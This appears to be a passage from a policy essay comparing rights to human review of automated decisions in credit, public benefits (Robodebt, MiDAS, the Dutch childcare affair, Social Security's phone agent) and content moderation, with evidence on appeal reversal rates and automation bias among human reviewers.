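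Spain has not adapted its consumer credit law. In early October the Commission gave it two months to do so, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) confirms that the November date then passed without a reform.

A directive binds governments, not private lenders, so a Spanish applicant cannot enforce Article 18 against a bank until Spain passes a law implementing it. Until then, Spanish courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The applicant can also rely on the GDPR, which applies directly but gives a right to human intervention in fewer cases.

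### A wrong entry in the file

Suppose the applicant with the score of 560 has never missed a payment, but the bureau has put a default by someone with the same name in the applicant's file. Without that default, the score would be 635 and the software would approve the loan.

In the US, the adverse action notice gives repayment history as the reason and identifies the bureau. The applicant orders the report, finds the default and disputes it. If the bureau deletes it after 30 days, the applicant can apply again and get the loan, perhaps six weeks after the refusal. This is slow, but the correction also helps with every later application. The process works less well if the company that reported the default carelessly confirms it, because no one at the lender has to look at the applicant's evidence.

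In an EU country that applies Article 18, the applicant can send the lender proof that the debt belongs to someone else. The reviewer can then disregard the entry and approve the loan before the bureau acts. But the entry stays in the bureau's file, where the next lender's software will find it, so the applicant also needs to have the bureau correct it, which the GDPR allows.

The European Union's directive helps a little here by requiring bureaus to have processes for keeping their data accurate and member states to ensure complaint procedures exist. Consumers should also hear about newly registered arrears within 30 days, though in a case of mistaken identity the notice might go to the person they were confused with.

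### Correct data and a poor judgment

Now suppose a different applicant has recently qualified as an electrician. This person earned €900 a month as an apprentice for the first half of the past year and has earned €2,700 a month since. The model uses the average monthly income for the year, €1,800. After living costs of €1,400 and a loan payment of €250, that leaves €150 a month. The lender requires €300, so the software rejects the application. The applicant's current pay would leave €1,050.

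In the US, the electrician would have nothing to dispute because every figure is correct. The notice would give insufficient income as the reason, which accurately describes what the model counted. The electrician can apply elsewhere or ask the lender to reconsider, but has no federal right to an answer from a person.

Under Article 18, the lender has to explain that it averaged a year's income. A good explanation would add that an average of €1,950 would have been enough, so the applicant knows to send the employment contract and recent payslips. The reviewer can then approve the loan based on current pay, but could also reasonably refuse it if the contract ends in two months.

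Colorado's law could lead to the same result if the lender accepts that a review is commercially reasonable. The law excludes scores and predictions from correction, so the applicant could not demand a corrected score, but the reviewer could override the decision based on it.

| Remedy | Wrong file entry | Correct data, poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notice | Points to the part of the file to check | Names the factor but changes nothing |
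| US credit-file dispute | Corrects the file, then the applicant reapplies | No use, because the file is accurate |
| Colorado review, from 2027 | Lender reconsiders, if commercially reasonable | The same, though the score stays |
| GDPR rights against the bureau | Explain the score and correct the file | Can lead to a new score but not a loan |
| Article 18 review | Lender can disregard the entry, but the file stays wrong | Lender can approve on evidence the model lacked |

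### Lenders' objections

Lenders value scoring models partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. Human reviewers vary, so one loan officer might approve the electrician while another might want to see a full year's pay. Sargeant and colleagues describe how this can harm groups with little credit history. Models' predictions tend to be less certain for people in these groups, so if a lender sends uncertain cases to unaided staff, these applicants wait longer and get less consistent decisions than others.

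That is a good argument against using manual review as the main route for hard cases. It is weaker against review on request, because the applicant has already received the model's decision and chosen to contest it. A lender can also reduce the variation by giving reviewers written criteria and having a second person check a sample of their decisions.

Consistency is also less valuable when the model repeats a mistake, as the averaging rule would by refusing every newly qualified electrician with the same figures. If reviewers record why they overturned a refusal, the lender can notice the pattern and change the rule, which helps people who never asked for a review.

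The consistency objection is strongest when an applicant has no new facts and just thinks the score is unfair. The reviewer cannot show that the model was wrong, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Overturning such refusals would mostly reward persistence. A reviewer has still done the job if they check the data, find nothing missing and uphold the refusal with reasons.

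The cost of human review depends heavily on the size of the loan. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 of 100,000 applications a year and a tenth of those refused ask for a review. At 45 minutes each and €50 an hour, the 3,000 reviews take 2,250 hours and cost €112,500, or about €1.13 per application. If reviewers approve 600 of the loans and each earns the lender €150, those loans bring in €90,000, which covers 80% of the cost of the reviews.

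A €37.50 review seems harder to justify for a €60 purchase on deferred payment, because it would probably cost far more than the lender earns from the sale. Handelsverband, Austria's retail association, welcomes the directive's aim of preventing excessive debt but warns of high bureaucratic costs for deferred-payment services. A five-minute check of identity and recent payments would cost about €4 and might be enough for such a small sum. Colorado's wording could excuse the lender from offering any review, which would save money but deny one to people who can borrow only small amounts.

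Crenshaw also objects to the cost of preparing for Colorado's rules when the final versions are due shortly before they apply and there is no published estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to prepare after publication. Lenders can reasonably ask for time to train reviewers, but they have known the statutory definition since May, and federal law already requires them to work out the reasons for each refusal.

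The Chamber also wants lenders to disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score itself, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model, but the scores from thousands of test applications might reveal much more. A lender can guard against that by looking for bulk requests, and still give the score to a person who wants to know how far below the cut-off they were.

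## Human review in public benefits and services

Unlike a refused borrower, who can try another lender, someone whose unemployment benefit stops has no other agency to apply to, and the benefit may be their only income. Many governments can also collect a supposed debt without first going to court, for example by keeping a tax refund. A wrong decision can therefore leave a claimant with no money for rent and a bill to pay.

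### Goldberg v. Kelly

The leading American case on human review of benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), predates the software. It concerned New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. Under the city's existing review process, a caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor approved the termination. A letter then gave the recipient the reasons and seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send this official a written statement but could not meet them. An independent state officer held a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and the authorities admitted that they missed their own deadlines for it.

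The Court ruled that a hearing has to come before the payments stop, because otherwise an eligible person may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It accepted that hearings cost money and that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but considered the harm to eligible people greater. The ruling requires timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients must be able to speak to the decision-maker, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must:

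- be impartial and have taken no part in the decision under review
- decide only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing
- state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

New York's senior official had the power to keep the payments going and had not made the first decision. But, like Uber's risk team in Kraków, the official never heard from the person concerned. The Court insisted on a conversation because many recipients could not write effectively, and because a speaker can respond to whatever seems to worry the decision-maker. Both reasons also count against making a web form the only way to contest a decision. The ruling does not address how much time or training the reviewer needs.

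Justice Hugo Black dissented. He objected that the judges were making law, and he predicted that agencies would investigate applicants for longer before paying them anything. That is a serious drawback, since the ruling does not protect people still waiting for a first payment. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to extend the requirement to disability insurance, partly because those decisions rest mainly on medical documents and the benefit does not depend on financial need. Disability recipients can therefore lose their payments before they speak to a decision-maker.

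### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The Law Society Journal reports that the welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter asking the person to disprove the claimed debt or pay it.

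Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, although the person owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the later royal commission, told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about this in 2017 but found it hard to believe the department was doing it.

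Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and asked employers for information, according to parts of the royal commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do this work themselves, and often had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled others to produce these documents.

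People who wanted to talk to someone had trouble finding the right number because the early letters sent them to a website and left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews. Recipients who did reach an officer still had to produce the payslips.

Some people reached a human authority at an independent tribunal. From 2017, its members ruled in individual cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, although an appeal might have led to a public precedent, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. The rulings spared each successful claimant a debt but did not help hundreds of thousands of others with the same problem.

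The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. It later refunded the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

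### Australian law after Robodebt

Australian social security law still lets the department head arrange for software to make decisions, which count as the head's own. A recipient can ask for a review by a department officer who was not involved, and can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. The tribunal has a panel for cases that raise wider issues, and other members must take the panel's guidance decisions into account, which makes it harder for a department to repeatedly lose the same argument unnoticed.

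From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations, including federal agencies, to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. The amendments do not create a right to human review. Under these rules, a Robodebt recipient could have read that the department used software, but would still have had to find the payslips. The royal commission also recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

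### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' wage records, sometimes spreading earnings over weeks in which the person had not worked. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who did not reply within ten days, or who chose an answer the software treated as an admission, could get an automatic finding of fraud.

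People had to repay the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount. For someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000, the total was $15,000 before interest. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. Calling the agency rarely helped, because it left most calls unanswered.

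The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, so about 10,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud even though an employee had been involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not measure how much staff improved the decisions.

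In a 2017 lawsuit settlement, the agency agreed to stop making automatic fraud findings. Michigan law now forbids a finding of deliberate fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently that the violation was intentional. This is stricter than a general requirement for human involvement because it specifies the judgment the person must make. The state also reduced the penalties, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle another lawsuit by people whose money it had taken.

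### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and can reclaim it if they were not entitled to it. For years it reclaimed a whole year's allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parent had not fully paid. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers 90%, and a parent can prove payments of only €9,500. In such a case the authority demanded the full €9,000 back, although a proportionate recalculation would have reduced the allowance to €8,550 and left the parent owing €450.

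From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which applications staff should check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a use the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the applications with the highest risk scores and could clear a parent, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

Parents who contested a decision often could not find out what evidence was missing. The authority left objections unanswered well beyond the legal deadlines, and some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. It also refused payment plans to many parents it had labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence. The courts offered little help, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment.

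A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Parliament introduced a hardship clause and made the recovery of benefits more proportionate. More than 40,000 people have been recognised as victims, and each receives at least €30,000. The recovery programme gives parents a personal case handler, which they had needed from the start, but many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

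Of the three cases, this one gives the least reason to blame automation. The model selected people for scrutiny, but officials applied the all-or-nothing rule and judges upheld it. A human reviewer who followed the same rule would have upheld the €9,000 demand.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government sets stricter requirements for systems whose mistakes would do more harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels.

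| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

The Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having a clerk sign off each result. Systems at Level II and above also need peer review, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to improve transparency,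 testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*.

Departments have some discretion over their scores because they fill in the questionnaire themselves. A department with strong safeguards can also deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that scores 55% of the maximum would normally be at level III, which starts just above 50%, but the deduction would move it to level II, where a human doesn't have to make the decision. A department running a scheme like Robodebt could also argue that its debts are reversible because it can refund the money, though this would ignore what happens to people who cannot pay their rent before the refund arrives.

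The directive is also an internal government policy. It requires departments to tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision, but it does not create a new right of appeal.

### Two US memoranda

US federal agencies had a duty to let people opt out of some AI systems, but it applied for only about four months. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, gave agencies until December 2024 to comply. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, requires human oversight and appeals but dropped the opt-out duty.

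| Duty to people affected | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and a chance to appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Where practicable, with an exception for fraud detection | Dropped |
| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required | No separate duty |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Required | No separate duty |

The right to appeal therefore remained largely intact, but the equivalent of the exit test no longer existed. Even if a federal agency had run a system like MiDAS, this change would not have affected people accused of fraud through it, because the exit provision had an exception for fraud detection. The change matters more to people who would rather have a person assess their claim from the start.

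M-25-21 applies these duties to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A chatbot that answers benefit questions would probably not qualify, even though it can keep a claimant from reaching the official who decides the claim.

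### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision about them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

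Article 86 would have helped the Dutch parents find out why the authority suspected them, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. A claimant who wants a decision reconsidered needs Article 22 of the GDPR, if the decision was solely automated, or an appeal under national law.

The date from which Article 86 applies to benefits systems is open to argument. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, as it did for credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, with a general start date of 2 August 2026, so a claimant could argue that the right already exists. An agency could reply that no benefits system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. The agency's reading seems more likely to prevail, so claimants should not rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

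### Social Security's phone agent

None of these rules directly addresses getting past an automated phone line. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced an AI phone agent on its national line in April 2025 and extended it to local offices. Callers say what they need, and the software answers or passes them to staff. It had answers to 74 common questions, according to the SSA OIG audit. Former officials told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that the previous administration had tested such a bot but held it back because its answers were not yet reliable enough.

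SSA now handles far more calls automatically, but its figures show that staff are also serving more callers than before. The table combines figures for the national line and local offices from October to April, the first seven months of each fiscal year.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 81.7 million | 80.4 million |
| Callers served by staff | 31.0 million | 34.7 million |
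| Callers served by automation | 6.7 million | 18.9 million |

Fiscal 2025 is a poor basis for comparison because the agency was still counting each automated response as a call. The 65% rise it reported in callers served that year is therefore probably too high.

The staff figures also don't show that phone service has shifted from local offices to the national line. Staff on the national line served 40% more callers than two years earlier, while local staff served 20% fewer by phone. Local staff usually know more about a case. *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, by Savin, Freitag and Borus, draws on interviews between July and September 2025 with 52 specialists who help people claim disability benefits. Several preferred calling local offices because staff there could see the details of a claim, while staff on the national line often told them to call the local office.

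NPR's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* (2025) reported that the Social Security Administration's phone system was sending calls meant for a local office to other offices, where staff often had no authority over the case. The agency denied this, then conceded the problem and announced a fix, according to NPR's *Social Security announces a phone service fix* (2025). One specialist told Savin and colleagues that it had become "pretty easy to get a human on the line", but that the human could not help. Specialists also lost a way to escalate difficult cases when the agency merged its ten regional offices into four.

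Reaching a person through the bot often depended on knowing what to say. Callers to the national line can say "agent", and many of the specialists learned to repeat a keyword until someone answered. This is harder for first-time callers and may be impossible for people whose speech the software does not understand. In about 25 informal test calls, AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* found that the bot sometimes could not answer basic questions and confused retirement benefits with a separate programme for people with low incomes. A legal aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically but still cut some clients off when it wrongly treated their question as answered.

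The worst individual cases involved people whose payments had stopped. AARP describes Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote part of Alaska, who closed her old bank account and could not reach anyone to register the new one. She was locked out of her online account, the callback she requested never came, and the nearest suitable office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually resolved the problem, but most people cannot count on that kind of help.

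These accounts do not show how often the system fails. The specialists deal mainly with people who already have problems, and most of the complaints date from the bot's first months. The agency's official table also has no row for callers who asked the bot for a person and did not get one, and the inspector general checked the phone statistics without auditing the new platform. Publishing the number of requests for staff, and how many succeeded, would show whether saying "agent" works as well for ordinary callers as for specialists.

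### Queues and arbitrary officials

Shorter queues are the strongest argument for automation at Social Security. If software handles the simple questions, staff have more time for people with complicated cases, and the increase in callers served by staff is consistent with that. The agency reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). This measure has counted callbacks as zero wait. Commissioner Frank Bisignano defended the method as standard in every industry, in testimony published by the Office of Rep. John Larson.

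Besides introducing the bot, the agency bought a phone system with more capacity, offered more callbacks and moved local staff to the national line, so the figures do not isolate the bot's contribution. The agency also lost about 7,500 employees in the year to January 2026, including more than 3,000 who had served visitors and callers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Some of the time that automation saved may therefore have made up for lost staff instead of giving claimants more access to the remaining employees.

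People who get through quickly by phone may still wait a long time for a decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SSA's processing centres had up to six million pending cases in 2025. By SSA's count, the backlog fell from 6.2 million in April 2025 to 4.9 million a year later.

Automation could also protect people from arbitrary officials. Savin and colleagues' interviewees described local staff who departed from national policy and seemed to invent their own rules. Staff at some offices sent away visitors who had no appointment without asking why they had come, although the policy allowed exceptions. Software would at least apply the same exceptions everywhere. Caputo argues that AI could also make government easier to oversee if agencies documented each system's purpose, tests and versions, and if judges deferred only to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

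Robodebt shows the limits of consistency, since it applied the same unlawful calculation to everyone. The kind of audit Caputo proposes might have caught the error early, because a few dozen cases with uneven earnings would have exposed it. But the department had already received warnings and lost tribunal cases, so an audit would have helped only if someone had the power and the will to stop the scheme.

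The case for automation is stronger when software grants a benefit than when it refuses or withdraws one, because people who are approved do not need a human to get their rent money back. The legal aid lawyer who spoke to AARP supported using AI to approve disability claims that clearly meet the standard, but worried about automatic refusals. California makes the same distinction for health insurers. Automatic approvals can still waste public money, so a government may reasonably limit them to clear cases or small sums.

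## Whether review corrects mistakes, and whether the reviewer must be human

The argument for giving people a route to a human reviewer depends on four claims:

1. Automated decisions contain errors that a review can find.
2. People who receive wrong decisions will ask for a review.
3. Reviewers will correct the errors.
4. Only a human can do this well, or only a human may do it, even if software would do it better.

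Lawmakers who guarantee human review have mostly assumed that these claims are true. The evidence supports some of them much better than others. Whether only a human should be allowed to decide is a moral question that experiments cannot settle.

### Reversals on appeal

Some of the best figures on reversals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that the largest of these insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. The insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in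 Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

Appeal rules may explain part of this gap. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. The other two markets have no such automatic step.

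A reversal does not prove that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. The doctor may have left out a test result and sent it with the appeal. In that case, the review still got the patient the treatment, but a clearer request form might have done so sooner. Insurers do not have to report which denials came from software, so 67% is not an error rate for automated decisions. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

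The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to contest online platforms' decisions, many of which are automated. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' official reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% for the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. These rates are a poor way to rank companies, because a marketplace that removes listings until sellers send a missing certificate would reverse most of its removals without having made many mistakes.

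It is also unclear how many of the contested decisions were automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large platforms filed for the same six months. TikTok marked 91% of its actions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its actions as manual, although it took them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but marked no actions as fully automated.

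Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, examined almost 3,000 contested decisions in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It issued more than 10,200 decisions in total, but in 72% of them it found for the user by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88%, although nobody had examined the content in those cases. The blog's figure of 85.5% for all such bodies may include defaults too.

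Default decisions matter most to people with suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but got the content it needed in fewer than 150 of them, and overturned the suspension in 35% of those. Everyone else could at best win a default decision, which does not oblige the platform to restore the account.

### The refusals that nobody contests

Suppose a company refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 80 of those win. If the reviewers were right, at least 80 of the 1,000 refusals, or 8%, were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the other 900.

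The 80% success rate does not tell us about those 900 people, because the people who appealed are not a random sample. They may have had the strongest cases, so that few of the other refusals were wrong. Or they may have had more time, money or confidence, in which case the other refusals could contain just as many mistakes. Let *N* be the number of refusals, *A* the number of appeals, *W* the number of successful appeals, and *e* the share of uncontested refusals that were wrong. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the overall error rate is:

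$$E = \frac{W + e(N - A)}{N}$$

In the example, *E* = 0.08 + 0.9*e*. The error rate is 8% if all uncontested refusals were right, 80% if they were wrong as often as contested ones, and 98% if they were all wrong.

Medicare Advantage has the same problem on a much larger scale. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Appeals changed about 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials were never appealed. The newer figure of 67% covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, so it does not necessarily mean that appeals have become less successful.

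A low number of reversals can be weak evidence that an insurer makes good decisions, because people may appeal few of its denials. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed just 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, and Kaiser reversed about half of those, so less than 1% of its denials changed on appeal. Kaiser may still make very good decisions, but the low number of reversals doesn't show that.

TikTok filed records of about 169 million moderation actions in the EU's database but listed 259 million in its own report, so the number of decisions is uncertain. It received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, which means users contested roughly 6% to 9% of its actions, depending on which count is used. Reversals amount to about 3% or 4% of all actions. These percentages are rough estimates because people can also complain about posts that a platform has left up.

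A company can estimate *e* by having reviewers check a random sample of uncontested refusals. If 15 out of 100 turn out to be wrong, *e* is about 15% and the overall error rate is about 22%. Because the sample is small, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 28%. The company should also reverse the 15 wrong refusals.

### How many people ask for a review

People may leave a denial unchallenged because they accept it, because their doctor suggests another treatment, or because they do not know that they can appeal. They may also give up because appeals can be complicated and slow. The Medicare data do not distinguish between these reasons. The share of denials that people appeal has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but nearly nine in ten are still not appealed.

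Even fewer people go on to take their dispute to an independent body. According to the blog analysis, users of the largest online services took 14,989 disputes to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Demand seems to depend partly on which disputes the bodies accept. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after it began accepting cases about Instagram and suspended accounts.

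Complaining can also be risky, because the DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. Platforms imposed about 1.65 million such suspensions in the same six months, more than 1.5 million of them on YouTube. Platforms need some defence against unfounded complaints, which slow down the handling of everyone else's. But a user who has already lost one appeal may leave a real mistake unchallenged rather than risk a suspension.

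Better reviewers do not help much when few people ask for a review. Suppose 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, 12% of the wrongly refused people ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. They would correct 19 of the 200 errors. Perfect reviewers would correct 24, while doubling the number of people who ask would raise the total from 19 to 38. For decisions that can leave someone without a home or medical care, it therefore makes sense to start some reviews automatically, as Medicare Advantage does after an insurer upholds a denial.

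### When reviewers follow the software

People often accept a computer's answer and discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

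Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion, but it still happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the study shows how strong the effect can be rather than how often it causes harm.

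Reviewers might be less swayed by the software if they decide before seeing its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

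When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference because the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random. Still, a refusal that quotes a clause of the bank's fraud policy could plausibly sway an analyst in the same way.

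*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, that pathologists in its trial became less accurate after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. But this percentage includes observations in which the AI was right. By the same measure, Chanda and colleagues' physicians dropped a correct answer in about 3% of decisions, which also sounds minor. Neither percentage shows how reviewers behave when the software is wrong, which is what matters to someone appealing a wrong decision.

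Training may help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public, and finds that the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of decisions and the public in 9.0%. The cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice, and the experiment cannot show which part of their training or background made the difference.

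### Four minutes per file

Reviewers also miss errors that have nothing to do with software. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued had not responded. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check whether the company's claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided in the company's favour and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% needed a corrected claim first. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection.

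In the same study, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the relevant passages in the file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about a quarter faster. They caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes, perhaps because checking a highlighted date takes less effort than finding it in 55 pages.

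The AI assistant used GPT-4.1, a model well behind those of late 2026, yet on its own it was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who worked with it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. For a court with four minutes per file, the results favour giving staff the assistant, though they do not clearly show that staff improve on the assistant's accuracy.

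### When overruling the software helps

Reviewers who never overrule the software don't improve its decisions, and those who do overrule it may make them worse. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, several studies find that judges often depart from an algorithm's recommendations. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, only some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the additional information they had.

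Research on other decisions is just as mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites evidence that staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer displayed it wrongly, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. It also cites evidence that judges' discretion widened racial disparities in who stayed in jail before trial.

Doctors do not reliably improve on AI either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not always do better than AI alone. Doctors in such trials typically work from the same written case as the AI, so they can add judgment but few new facts.

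*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, in which social workers decided in group discussions which reports of possible harm to investigate. They had information that the risk-scoring algorithm lacked, and they knew which information it used. When they could see the algorithm's score, hospital stays for child injuries fell by 21%. The researchers estimate that people and algorithm together made better decisions than either would have made alone.

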